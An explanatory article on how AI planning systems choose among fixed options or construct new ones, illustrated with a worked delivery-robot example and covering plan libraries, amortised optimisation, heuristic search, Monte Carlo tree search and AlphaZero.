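# Selective and constructive deliberation in AI planning: how systems build, compare and choose among alternative futures

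## Choosing among given options and building new ones

In artificial intelligence, planning means deciding what to do by working out beforehand where different courses of action would lead. Planning programs direct robots around warehouses, find routes through road networks and play board games. Planning is part of deliberation, which Ghallab, Nau and Traverso describe in *Automated Planning and Acting* as deciding which actions to undertake, and how to perform them, to achieve an objective. They include reasoning during action as well as before it.

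A deliberating system may be given its options, in which case it only has to score them and take the best, or it may have to build them from smaller parts before it can compare them. Psychologists make the same distinction in human choice. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, point out that most laboratory studies provide the options, such as a row of buttons, whereas a traveller who has missed a train has to think up ways to pass the time until the next one. Kaiser, Simon and colleagues, in *The cognitive and neural basis of option generation and subsequent choice*, designed a task that resembles the traveller's situation, in which the surroundings do not define the possible actions and the person has to generate them.

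### The working vocabulary

A state describes how things stand at one moment, in as much detail as the problem needs. For a courier robot, that might be its position and battery charge. An action is something the system can do to change the state, such as driving to the next junction. A plan is an arrangement of actions that leads towards a goal, in the simplest case a sequence. A sequence is too rigid when the robot will discover something important on the way. It then needs a conditional plan, which specifies what to do for each thing it may find out. A policy is more general still, since it is a rule that assigns an action to every state, including states that no sensible plan would pass through.

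A world model is whatever a planner uses to predict the next state from the current state and an action. Nau (2025), in *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, writes this prediction as s′ = γ(s, a), where s is the current state, a the action, γ the prediction function and s′ the next state. The planner can feed s′ back in with another action to predict the state after that, and so on. One simulated sequence of actions and predicted states is called a rollout. If an action can have several outcomes, the model has to supply a probability for each. The usual framework for this is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from state to state under each action, and the rewards for those moves.

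Molina (2026), in *What is an Intelligent System?*, notes that roboticists also use "world model" to mean a system's running record of its surroundings, which its sensors keep up to date. Planning depends on the predictive kind of world model, because a record of where the furniture stands is not enough to predict what will happen if the robot pushes a chair.

An option is anything a planner can choose, whether a single action or a whole plan. Kalis and colleagues define options more narrowly for people, as "representations of candidates for goal-directed action", and exclude plans because having a plan already involves some commitment to carrying it out. A computer can hold fifty complete plans at once without being committed to any of them, so the restriction makes little sense in AI planning. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, "option" is a technical term for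 a group of lower-level actions that the program treats as one, the way "making dinner" includes chopping and frying. "Multi-step action" is a less confusing name for such a group.

The generator is the part of a system that produces candidate options, and the evaluator is the part that scores or ranks them.

### Proposing, promoting and acting

Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, divides deliberation into three operations, which he calls propose, promote and act. The generator proposes one or more candidates x₁, …, xₙ based on the current state s. This step can involve chance, so the same state may yield different candidates on different occasions. The evaluator then promotes the candidates by giving each xᵢ a weight vᵢ, which may also depend on the state. Finally, the system acts on the weighted candidates, in the simplest case by carrying out the one with the largest weight.

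In this scheme, an evaluator may score each candidate separately, or it may compare candidates with one another without scoring them, as a sorting procedure does. The scheme also covers processes that act without picking one candidate. Natural selection, one of Sourbut's cases, shifts the proportions of competing genomes in a population and rarely settles on a single one.

Some systems also generate and evaluate options in a single process. Generator and evaluator are roles, and a system may not have a separate module for each. Kalis and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in people. Nobody wondering what to do considers buying seven cans of tomatoes as one option and buying eight as another, so some crude evaluation may already be under way while the options are forming.

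In the limiting case n is always 1, so the evaluator has nothing to compare and the single candidate passes straight into action. Sourbut calls this reaction. He accepts the odd consequence that everything fits the scheme, even a rock, which always "proposes" the one thing it does. Calling something a deliberator in this sense therefore says almost nothing about it. The scheme becomes informative when we ask how many candidates there are and how they arose. Sourbut notes that the set of proposals is fixed in some systems and flexible in others, and he thinks most discussions pay too much attention to promoting at the expense of proposing.

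The limiting case and the remark about fixed and flexible proposals yield three grades:

- Reaction: the system only ever produces one candidate, so it compares nothing.
- Selective deliberation: the system weighs several options, but they come from a set that was already complete before it met the problem.
- Constructive deliberation: the system assembles its options from parts while it is solving the problem.

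Constructive deliberation can build new options from existing parts. Nau's lecture slides describe a New Caledonian crow trying to get a bucket of food out of a vertical pipe. The crow tried a piece of wire, failed, then bent the wire into a hook and pulled the bucket up. Crows also make hooks in the wild from sticks and leaves, so this one already had the technique and only had to apply it to wire. In an example from Molina that is closer to ordinary engineering, a design program receives a customer's specifications for an elevator and searches for a combination of cabin, cables, door and motor that satisfies them. One objection is that the existing catalogue of components already fixes, in a sense, everything that could be built from it, and this matters more once a system can add new actions. Still, nobody had to list finished elevators for the program to choose from.

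"Selective deliberation" and "constructive deliberation" are not standard terms. The literature uses "option generation" and "evaluation", mostly in psychology, and "planning" and "action selection", mostly in AI. None of these terms matches the three grades exactly. Molina reserves "deliberative" for systems that represent their goals explicitly, generate possible courses of action by predicting their effects, and apply a criterion to pick the best. His "reactive" systems respond to a situation immediately, for instance through stored situation-action patterns or a neural network that has learned a policy. A program that scores a list of ready-made plans does not fully fit either description, because it compares options, unlike a reactive system, but does not generate them. The separate term "selective deliberation" is meant to cover this middle case.

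In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) present a taxonomy of what researchers study in language models. It has one entry for comparing and selecting alternatives and another for developing them ("not just pick from given choices"). They applied it to papers from four large AI conferences between 2023 and 2025. Of the 2,149 papers that dealt directly with planning and decision-making, 93.0% were labelled for comparison and selection and 77.8% for option generation.

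The gap is consistent with Sourbut's complaint that proposing is neglected, but it is weak evidence. Language models assigned the labels, and the two human experts who reviewed a sample of 50 papers checked broad domains, not these finer skills. A label also shows only that a paper deals with a skill, so a paper can have both labels without testing whether a model that chooses well can also build new options.

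Behaviour alone often doesn't show a system's grade of deliberation. Molina observes that a reactive system may look rational from outside even though it isn't maximising anything internally. A robot that takes the shortest road may be following a rule for that junction, choosing from a list of roads, or constructing a route from a map. Robots using these three methods behave differently only when circumstances change, for example when a road closes and neither the rule nor the list allowed for the closure.

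### The delivery problem

For example, a robot must get from a depot to a clinic in the least time. It can cross a river by bridge or ferry, and a riverside path joins the two crossings.

| Leg | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Depot to bridge | 10 |
| Bridge to clinic, if the bridge is open | 10 |
| Depot to ferry | 20 |
| Ferry to clinic | 20 |
| Bridge to ferry, by the riverside path | 15 |

The bridge is open with probability 0.7, and the robot learns whether it is open only on arrival there. Driving back from the bridge to the depot takes the same 10 minutes as driving out. The robot's memory holds two plans:

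- "Bridge, and if it is closed return to the depot and take the ferry."
- "Ferry."

In the terms above, a state is the robot's position and what it has found out about the bridge: nothing yet, open, or closed. The actions are moves along the legs. The table and the figure of 0.7 make up the world model. The first stored plan is conditional, while the second is a sequence of moves without branches. Neither uses the riverside path.

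A purely reactive robot might set off for the ferry every time because that is its only response. A selective deliberator would score the two stored plans and choose the better one. A constructive deliberator might have no stored plans. It would join the legs in the table into routes, with a branch at the bridge for each situation it might find there.

### Where planners differ

Planners for a problem like this can get their options from a person who writes them, a search procedure that joins legs one at a time, or a trained network that generates them. Even this small map has endlessly many routes, because the table allows driving to the bridge and back any number of times before taking the ferry. Any generator therefore has to leave some routes out, and if it leaves out a good one, even an accurate evaluator cannot recover it.

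Systems also differ in how they predict the consequences of each option. A robot choosing a route can add up the time for each leg in its world model, or it can rely on how long similar trips took in the past. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews this contrast in people, where the first method is called "model-based" and the second "model-free". Model-based choice is slower and takes more computation, but it works from states the chooser has never encountered, whereas model-free choice needs earlier experience.

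The two-step task is the standard experiment for separating model-based from model-free choice. Participants make one choice, which leads by chance to one of several further states, where they make a second choice that may earn money. When a reward follows a rare transition, only a model-based chooser can take that rarity into account when deciding what to do next time. The original study found a mixture of both kinds of choice in people. Later work has made this result harder to interpret, because some more elaborate model-free methods can produce choices that look model-based, and a model-based planner with wrong assumptions about the task can look model-free.

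A planner also needs a rule for comparing plans. Molina distinguishes goals that are conditions, which a state either meets or fails to meet, from goals that are preferences, which only rank the alternatives. The delivery problem has one of each, since the robot must reach the clinic and should do so in the least time. But the first stored plan's duration depends on the bridge, so "least time" could mean the shortest time on average or the shortest time if things go badly. The planner needs some such definition before it can rank the two plans.

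Finally, planners differ in when they stop. With K choices at each of N steps, there are Kᴺ sequences, so three choices at each of ten steps give 59,049. In addition to the ordinary planning problem, Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a "metalevel" problem of deciding whether to extend the tree of possibilities further and in which direction. In one proposal they review, the planner estimates whether more information could change its decision and how much it would expect to gain from that change.

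Deliberation also takes time, so a minute of computation at the depot delays the delivery by a minute. Rao (2013), in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, observes that an agent under real-time constraints has to balance time for thinking against time for acting, and reconsidering its options against committing to a plan it has already chosen. A robot that has followed the first stored plan to a closed bridge must decide whether to turn back, as the plan specifies, or spend time looking at the map again.

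## Planners that choose from a fixed set

A selective planner starts with a fixed set of options, X. It computes a score v(x, s) for each option x in the current state s, then carries out the option with the highest score, x* = argmax v(x, s) over all x in X. If the score measures something to be minimized, such as time, the planner chooses the option with the lowest score instead.

In the delivery problem, X contains two plans. Suppose the robot wants the shortest time on average. The bridge plan takes 20 minutes if the bridge is open. If the bridge is closed, the robot spends 10 minutes driving there, 10 driving back and 40 on the ferry, for a total of 60. The average is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 60 = 32 minutes. The ferry plan always takes 40, so the robot chooses the bridge plan.

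Accurate scoring matters here. If the bridge is open with probability p, the bridge plan averages 60 − 40p minutes, which is less than 40 only when p is above 0.5. A robot that wrongly put p at 0.4 would expect the bridge plan to take 44 minutes and would choose the ferry, losing eight minutes on average. Correcting the estimate would recover those eight minutes, but further corrections would gain nothing, because x* belongs to X whatever v is, and the best plan in X averages 32 minutes. From a closed bridge, the robot could reach the ferry in 15 minutes by the riverside path, but the stored plan takes 30 because it goes back through the depot. The robot's world model contains all these figures, but the robot cannot use the path because neither plan on its list includes it.

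### Scoring a list of actions

Many reinforcement-learning agents run this procedure at every step, with single actions as the options. An agent that plays a simple video game may have a list A of six joystick moves. For each move a, it estimates Q(s, a), the expected total future reward from making that move in state s and choosing well afterwards (later rewards usually count for less). It then chooses the move with the highest estimate, a* = argmax Q(s, a) over all a in A. The agent learned its Q-values during training, so it doesn't have to simulate anything when it chooses.

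Sourbut's *Deliberation Everywhere* counts reinforcement learning agents that learn an expected reward for each action on a fixed list as deliberators "in a very basic way". Their designers hard-code the proposals and the rule for the final choice, and only the scoring is learned. Policy-gradient methods, another family of reinforcement learning, also use a fixed list but learn a probability for each action instead. A steering wheel has no finite list of positions, so designers may divide its range into steps or draw candidate angles from a preset distribution, and the same analysis applies. If a trained network outputs one angle directly, Sourbut calls this a learned reaction.

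A fixed list of moves is less confining than a fixed list of whole plans. Suppose the delivery robot had learned accurate Q-values, with each minute counting as −1. At a closed bridge, returning to the depot would have a value of −50 and taking the riverside path a value of −35. The robot would take the path and so follow a route that is in neither stored plan. But it would never have considered that route as an option, because it would have chosen each move separately from a short list, using values learned from earlier experience. So it deliberates selectively about moves but does not deliberate about routes.

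### Libraries of ready-made plans

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are programs organised around their information about the world (beliefs), the goals they might pursue (desires) and the courses of action they have committed to (intentions). They usually choose among whole plans from a library supplied by a developer. Each plan specifies the goal it serves, the conditions under which it applies and the steps to carry out. When the agent adopts a goal, it looks up the plans that apply and picks one. The developer can also rank the plans by preference, and an agent that always takes the first applicable plan hardly compares the alternatives.

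Such libraries also have practical problems. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* describes a library as usually a loose collection of plans for goals and subgoals. Developers are also tempted to write immediate reactions as ordinary plans in the same collection, although the right reaction to an event may depend on which goal the agent is pursuing.

BDI agents can generate plans as well as choose from a fixed set. The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) identifies 62 works on planning and groups them into plan generation, plan selection and plan optimisation (modifying plans the agent already has). *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) describes several systems that generate new plans while the agent is running, some by reusing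 plans that a developer wrote by hand.

### Adding lookahead to a plan library

One improvement is to let the agent predict where a stored plan will lead before committing to it. Hübner, Burattini and colleagues (2025), in *Reflexive anticipatory reasoning by BDI agents*, built such an agent and tested it on a grid with walls. Its library holds a one-step plan for each of the eight directions, and it prefers the step that brings it closest to the destination. Following this preference works on open ground, but at a wall the agent may prefer to step right and then prefer to step back left, so it moves back and forth between two squares forever.

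For the lookahead, a copy of the agent runs inside a simulator and always follows its first preference. This simulates only one future, so the computation grows in proportion to that future's length. The simulation stops if the copy reaches the destination or runs into a problem, which a developer can define as a missed deadline, an undesirable state or, in the grid, a return to a square it has visited.

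The simplest version gives up if it foresees a problem. Three other versions search for a way round, trying the less preferred steps that the library offers until they reach a square from which the usual preferences lead to the destination. They differ in whether they start by changing a decision near the present, one near the predicted problem, or one in between. With a single straight wall, the results were:

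| Version | Reached the destination | States visited in simulation | Actions taken | Times it passed over its first preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict and give up | No | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Search, deviating early | Yes | 8,414 | 15 | 7 |
| Search, deviating midway | Yes | 6,415 | 15 | 4 |
| Search, deviating late | Yes | 2,578 | 19 | 3 |

Deviating late needed the fewest simulated states here but gave a longer path. With a U-shaped wall the order reversed, and early deviation needed about half as many states as late deviation. In an H-shaped layout all three visited more than 11,000 states. Removing the northward steps from the library, on the assumption that the developer knew they were unnecessary, cut that figure by about 35%. A smaller library speeds up the search, but if it is too small it may not contain a way round.

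The version that gives up has a world model and runs rollouts, but it compares only two options, going ahead and not starting. The delivery robot also needed a world model to produce its estimates of 32 and 40 minutes, but it had only two plans to choose from. Predicting consequences improves the scores, but a planner with excellent predictions can still be purely selective.

The three searching versions are harder to classify because they select individual steps but construct whole plans. Hübner and colleagues describe their approach as "choosing alternative options already available", which is accurate for the individual steps. But the agent chains these steps into a sequence that nobody had written down, and adds that sequence to its library as the preferred plan.

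Hübner and colleagues also ran the agent, using midway deviation, in a grid where walls appeared and disappeared at random. The agent now stopped simulating when the probability of its predicted future fell below a threshold. With the threshold at 0.9 and a 10% chance of a wall changing at each step, it crossed the grid in only 30% of episodes, because the search often ran past the time limit. Lower thresholds worked better when the grid changed slowly. An agent that made a random move when its first preference looked bad always got across, though by a much longer path. Once the chance of a change exceeded 40%, the random agent's paths were about as short as the planner's, although it did no searching. The exact numbers apply only to this environment, but the results show that lookahead can take more computation than its benefits justify.

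### Answers learned in advance

Q-values and plan libraries reduce the work a planner does when choosing, because a training process or a developer did that work earlier. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) covers the general technique for repeatedly solving similar problems. A model learns to predict the solutions and can produce them many orders of magnitude faster than a conventional optimiser. The term "amortized" comes from accounting, and here it means that the heavy computation used in training is spread over all the later uses.

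*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, contrasts amortised optimisation with direct optimisation, which computes an answer when the problem arises. If L(x, s) measures how bad answer x is for problem s, a direct optimiser looks for the x that minimises L(x, s). An amortised optimiser starts with a set of problems s₁, …, sₘ and good solutions x₁, …, xₘ. It adjusts the parameters φ of a function f until f(sᵢ; φ) is close to xᵢ across the whole set. It then answers a new problem s with f(s; φ).

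The distinction between direct and amortised optimisation is separate from the one between selecting and constructing. When the delivery robot works out the average times of its two stored plans, it optimises directly over a fixed set. A Q-learning agent also has a fixed set but uses amortised scores. A network trained on thousands of maps might output a whole delivery route that no one had stored, but if it produced only that route, it would be reacting, however good the route was. Systems often mix direct and amortised optimisation, and *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a commentary on the Conjecture essay, treats them as two ends of a spectrum.

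Amortised answers depend heavily on their training examples. In Conjecture's chess example, a search program needs only the rules and a lot of computation, while a player that relies entirely on learned responses would have to see millions of games. Learned responses may also fail in situations far from their training examples. Direct optimisation is harder when there are very many possible actions, outcomes are random or part of the situation is hidden. The Go program AlphaGo combines the two methods by using learned move suggestions and position estimates to guide a tree search.

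### Whether good proposals can replace comparison

If a system's first proposal is good enough, it may not need a second one to compare it with. Sourbut tests this by contrasting gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, with natural selection. Gradient descent reduces a network's error L(θ) by repeatedly replacing its parameters θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the error rises fastest and η is the step size. Each step generates one candidate change and applies it. Natural selection acts on a great many variants, most of them produced by more or less random mutation, and the fitter ones tend to spread.

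Sourbut argues that natural selection and gradient descent can reach similar results under the right conditions, and that gradient descent uses far fewer resources. Natural selection compares vastly more candidates, so gradient descent's efficiency must come from the quality of its proposals.

Gradient descent still involves evaluation, because the gradient comes from the error function. Of all the directions in which a small step could go, −∇L(θ) reduces the error fastest, so the formula takes the place of comparing candidate directions one by one. This requires an error that changes smoothly with the parameters, which rules out choices between discrete options such as a bridge and a ferry. Engineers may still compare several step sizes, and after every step there is a choice between continuing and stopping, which may depend on how well the network does on data held back from training. The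 steepest direction also reflects only the error near the current parameters, so following it can lead away from the best route to a low error.

Sourbut finds the same pattern in plants. Moss and climbing plants both spread up trees, so they search a space with the same few dimensions, but climbers find the light much faster. Their tendrils tend to grow upwards and towards light and seldom double back, whereas moss spreads more or less at random. The comparison is informal, and moss differs from climbers in many other ways. Still, both cases make it plausible that a good rule for proposing candidates can remove much of the need to compare them. They don't establish that a learned generator will be that good, since people designed the gradient rule and evolution produced the tendrils.

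### What a longer list buys

A simple statistical model puts numbers on the trade between better proposals and more comparison. Suppose the quality of each candidate is an independent draw from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and a perfect evaluator always picks the best. The formula that Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives for ranked samples then yields the expected quality of the best of n candidates, in standard deviations above the mean:

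E(n) = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

Here φ(x) is the density of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the probability that the other n − 1 candidates all fall below x. Any of the n candidates could be the best, hence the factor n. Evaluating the integral numerically gives:

| Candidates | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

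If routes across a large city took 60 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 10, the best of 10 would take about 45 minutes, the best of 100 about 35 and the best of 1,000 about 28. Going from 10 candidates to 100 saves roughly ten minutes, and the next 900 save only seven more. Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives √(2 ln n) as a simple upper bound on the expected best. To double that bound, a planner must raise its number of candidates to the fourth power, for example from 10 to 10,000.

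The table also shows how much better a generator must be to match the gain from choosing among more candidates. If its average proposal is 2.51 standard deviations better, a single proposal does as well, on average, as the best of 100 from the old generator, chosen by a perfect evaluator. If the better generator has the same spread, taking the best of ten of its proposals adds another 1.54 standard deviations.

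Real lists usually gain less than this because near-copies of the same plan are not independent draws, and routes can't be faster than the roads allow. Gwern shows that with an imperfect evaluator, the top-scoring candidate becomes less likely to be the true best as the list grows.

Some autonomous driving planners choose from a fixed list of trajectories, typically derived from recordings of human drivers, while others generate a few new ones for each scene. In *SparseDriveV2*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) lengthened the list of an existing planner of the first type from 1,024 trajectories to 16,384. Its score rose from 85.02 to 87.35 on NAVSIM, a driving benchmark that rewards progress and penalises collisions, among other things. Each doubling of the list added between 0.45 and 0.78 points. At 32,768 trajectories, training ran out of memory.

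Sun and colleagues then split each trajectory into a path and a speed profile. Combining 1,024 paths with 256 speed profiles gives 262,144 trajectories. Their planner scores paths and speed profiles separately, narrows them down to 20 of each, and compares the 400 combinations in detail. On an earlier version of the benchmark, it scored 92.0, against 91.7 for the best proposal-generating planner in their comparison.

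The experiment shows that a planner can drive well on this benchmark without generating new paths or speeds, provided it has enough of them to combine. This is a narrower conclusion than the paper's subtitle, "Scoring is All You Need". The lead of 0.3 points is small, and the planners differ in more than the source of their candidates. Better scoring also contributed a good deal. With the list held at 262,144 candidates, moving from the weakest scoring method Sun and colleagues tested to the strongest added 2.4 points, while quadrupling the list to that size added 1.4. The list is a borderline case of a fixed set, because every combination is settled in advance but the planner assembles only the promising ones after it has observed the road. A list that stored every trajectory whole had already reached its memory limit.

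### When a fixed set is the right design

A fixed set suits driving because a trajectory close to the ideal one is usually good enough. The trajectories in this experiment cover only four seconds, and one a few centimetres to the side of the ideal will often do. Still, *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (2025) argues that fixed sets adapt too coarsely to the details of a scene, while small sets of generated proposals miss much of the range of possible trajectories, and it combines the two.

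A short list is also easier to check. An engineer can test two delivery plans under every condition of the bridge, but it is much harder to test a program that may produce a different route each day. A clinic that requires every route to be inspected might reasonably accept an average of 32 minutes in return. Fixed sets also suit decisions that recur in much the same form and cases where there is no time to search, as in the grid whose walls kept moving.

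Planners that choose from a fixed set work badly when a good plan depends on a combination of steps that changes from case to case. With three choices at each step, every extra step triples the number of plans, so a complete library soon becomes too large to store. A stored plan that is close to the right one doesn't help if a single wrong step makes it fail, as when a robot arrives at a locked door without the key.

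## Building branching futures by search

A planner with no stored plan for a locked door can still discover that it needs the key, by simulating the trip before it sets off. Forward search is the basic procedure, and it works the same way whatever notation describes the states and actions:

1. List the actions that are possible in the current state s.
2. For each action a, use the world model to predict the next state, s′ = γ(s, a).
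3. Do the same from every predicted state, until the simulated sequences reach the goal or a depth limit.
4. Work back from the ends of the sequences to the start, giving each state the value of its best continuation.

The predicted states form a tree, with the current state at the root. The robot controls some of the branches in this tree, such as whether to drive to the bridge or the ferry. Chance controls others, such as whether the bridge turns out to be open. Values pass back differently through the two kinds of branch point. Where the robot decides, it can count on taking the quickest branch. Where chance decides, it has to average over the branches, weighting each by its probability. If V(s) is the expected number of minutes left from state s, then

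V(s) = min over a of [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

where c(s, a) is the time that action a takes, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that it leads to s′, the sum runs over the possible next states, and V is zero at the clinic. A planner that took the minimum at chance points too would assume an open bridge every time and predict a 20-minute trip.

In a two-player game, an opponent controls every other move. The planner assumes that the opponent will pick the branch that is worst for the planner, a rule called minimax. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces the combination of minimax, lookahead and an evaluation function, which scores positions, to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also combined search with an evaluation function.

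### The delivery problem worked backwards

For the delivery robot, the calculation starts near the clinic and moves back to the depot:

| State | Calculation | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|
| At the ferry | Cross | 20 |
| At the depot, bridge known to be closed | 20 + 20 | 40 |
| At the bridge, closed | Riverside path: 15 + 20 = 35; return to depot: 10 + 40 = 50 | 35 |
| At the bridge, open | Cross | 10 |
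| Arriving at the bridge | Average over chance: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 35 | 17.5 |
| At the depot, bridge unknown | Bridge: 10 + 17.5 = 27.5; ferry: 20 + 20 = 40 | 27.5 |

Taking the quickest option at each decision point gives a conditional plan: drive to the bridge, cross if it is open, and otherwise take the riverside path to the ferry. This plan, which is not one of the robot's stored plans, takes 27.5 minutes on average, 4.5 less than the stored bridge plan and 12.5 less than the stored ferry plan. The search doesn't have to follow the endless routes back and forth between depot and bridge, because it can discard any loop that returns the robot to a state it has already been in, since such a loop only uses up time.

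The new plan also makes the robot less vulnerable to a bad estimate. If the bridge is open with probability p, the plan takes 45 − 25p minutes on average, which beats the ferry's 40 minutes whenever p is above 0.2. With only the stored plans, a robot that wrongly put p at 0.4 would have chosen the ferry. With the riverside path available, the same robot would expect to take 35 minutes by heading for the bridge, and would correctly do so.

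### How quickly the tree grows

Choosing among three actions at each of ten steps gives 59,049 possible sequences. If chance can make each action turn out in two ways, each step multiplies the number of branches by six, and the tree has about 60 million endpoints after ten steps.

The number of conditional plans is far larger, because a plan needs an instruction for each situation that might arise. With three actions and two outcomes over ten steps, a complete plan covers 1,023 possible situations, so there are 3¹⁰²³ plans, a number with 489 digits. Forward search finds the best plan by visiting about 12 million decision points, because it chooses the best action at each one separately, without listing complete plans. However, each extra step still makes the search six times longer.

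Planners have three main ways of cutting the work down: estimating which branches deserve attention, starting from the goal, and sampling.

### Heuristic search

A heuristic is a quick estimate of how good a state is. Heuristic search uses these estimates to decide which part of the tree to build. In its best-known form, A*, the program keeps a queue of states it has reached but not yet explored and ranks them by f = g + h, where g is the cost of reaching the state and h is the heuristic's estimate of the remaining cost. The program removes the state with the lowest f, adds the states that follow from it to the queue, and repeats until the state it removes is the goal. If h never overestimates the remaining cost, no other route to the goal has a lower cost than the one found.

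Suppose the robot is at a closed bridge. Every route from there to the clinic ends with the 20-minute ferry crossing, so h = 20 is a safe estimate everywhere except at the clinic, where h = 0. The depot is 10 minutes away, so its f is 10 + 20 = 30. The ferry is 15 minutes away, so its f is 15 + 20 = 35. A* therefore explores the depot first. Reaching the ferry through the depot takes 30 minutes, so A* uses the direct 15-minute route instead and finds the clinic at f = 35. It then stops because nothing else in the queue has a lower f. A more accurate heuristic would have given the depot its true remaining time of 40 minutes, raising its f to 50, and A* would never have explored it.

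Plain A* returns a sequence without branches. For a conditional plan, the program must also average over what chance may do.

Chess programs usually can't search to the end of the game, so they stop at some depth and score the positions there. They also prune, cutting off branches without exploring them. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes both safe and risky kinds of pruning in the chess program Stockfish. Alpha-beta pruning is safe because it cuts a branch only when another branch is provably at least as good. Null move pruning is risky because it assumes that passing a turn would be worse than any real move, which is usually true in chess but fails in some endgames.

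People also prune branches when they plan. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe an experiment in which the best sequence of choices led through large losses before reaching the gains. Participants planned along several branches but dropped those that looked unpromising. This saves effort, but in such a task it can discard the best plan, which looks unpromising at first.

### Searching backward from the goal

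Backward search starts from the goal. It looks for actions that would achieve the goal, replaces the goal with what one of those actions requires, and repeats this until it reaches something that is already true. Suppose the robot's goal is to be at the clinic. Two legs end there, one by bridge and one by ferry. The first requires the robot to be at the bridge and the bridge to be open, and the second requires the robot to be at the ferry. The robot can get to the ferry from the depot or along the riverside path, and both starting points are within reach.

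Backward search helps when many actions are possible but few of them matter. If a hundred other roads led out of the depot, forward search would have to consider them all, whereas backward search would look only at roads leading to the bridge or the ferry. A program can also search from both ends until the two halves meet. With three branches at each step in either direction, two five-step searches produce 243 sequences each, whereas a single ten-step search produces 59,049.

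Backward search needs a world model that can run in reverse, and many learned models only predict forward. It is also difficult when many different states satisfy the goal. "Checkmate" describes a vast number of positions, so a chess program working backward would have little basis for choosing which one to start from. The delivery robot also can't open the bridge, so backward search has to treat whether it is open as something to check on arrival.

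### Monte Carlo tree search

Sampling explores a small part of the tree and concentrates on the branches that have done well so far. According to Plaat, Monte Carlo tree search unsettled game programmers when it appeared in 2006, because they had learned to make sure their programs tried every move. The new method skipped some moves by design, yet it worked much better than minimax in Go.

The program repeats four steps until its time runs out:

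- Selection: it starts at the root and follows promising branches until it reaches a state with untried actions.
- Expansion: it adds one of the resulting states to the tree.
- Simulation: it plays on from there, often with random actions, until the game or trip ends.
- Backup: it records the result at every state it passed through.

Chance needs no separate calculation. Each simulation draws one outcome with the right probability, so the averages come to reflect those probabilities.

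The selection step has to balance branches with good results against branches that the program has hardly tried. The usual rule is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds for trees". As *A New Method for Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2016) sets it out, the program picks the branch j with the highest value of

X̄ⱼ + C √(ln n / nⱼ)

where X̄ⱼ is the average reward from branch j, nⱼ is the number of times the program has tried it, n is the number of visits to the state where the branches start, and C sets how much exploring the program does. *Amplifying Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Focusing on the Unknown* (2024) gives √2 as the default for C.

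Suppose the delivery robot scores a trip of t minutes as 1 − t/60 and has run six simulations from the depot. In two, the robot by chance found the bridge closed and returned through the depot, taking 60 minutes and scoring 0 each time. In the other four, it went straight across by ferry in 40 minutes and scored 0.33. With C = √2, the bridge branch has a UCT value of 0 + 1.34 = 1.34 and the ferry branch 0.33 + 0.95 = 1.28. The seventh simulation therefore goes to the bridge, although its average so far is lower. The bridge will be open in most later simulations. The same rule applies at the closed bridge, where repeated trials will come to favour the riverside path over returning to the depot. With enough simulations the search settles on the 27.5-minute plan, whereas stopping after six would have led it to choose the ferry.

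### AlphaZero and MuZero

Monte Carlo tree search made Go programs much stronger, but they could not beat world champions until they combined it with neural networks. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, and AlphaZero followed in 2017 with a simpler design that also played chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

AlphaZero's network takes a position s and returns two things: a probability pₐ for each move a, and a value v, its estimate of the game's result. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, the move probabilities control the breadth of the tree and the values control its depth. Moves with a low probability get little attention, and v takes the place of playing the game out to the end. A common selection rule for this kind of search picks the move with the highest

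Q(s, a) + c · pₐ · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the average value found after move a, c sets the amount of exploration, and N(s) and N(s, a) count the visits to the position and the trials of the move. A move that looks likely to the network gets tried early, but its bonus shrinks with every trial.

AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. After each search, the visit counts at the root gave a new set of move probabilities π, usually better than the network's own guess p because they drew on lookahead. Training then reduced

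(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result of the game. The terms pull the value estimate towards that result, pull the move probabilities towards the search's, and keep the network's parameters θ small (the c here is a separate constant). The improved network then guided the next search. This is amortised optimisation of the kind described earlier, with search supplying the examples.

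Silver and colleagues matched AlphaZero against Stockfish over 100 games of chess. AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, while searching about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. The comparison reveals little about total computation, because the two programs ran on very different hardware and AlphaZero had used 5,000 specialised processors to generate its training games. But it does show how much a good generator can reduce the searching needed to choose a move. AlphaZero's network proposed single moves, and the search joined them into sequences instead of choosing from a list of good lines of play.

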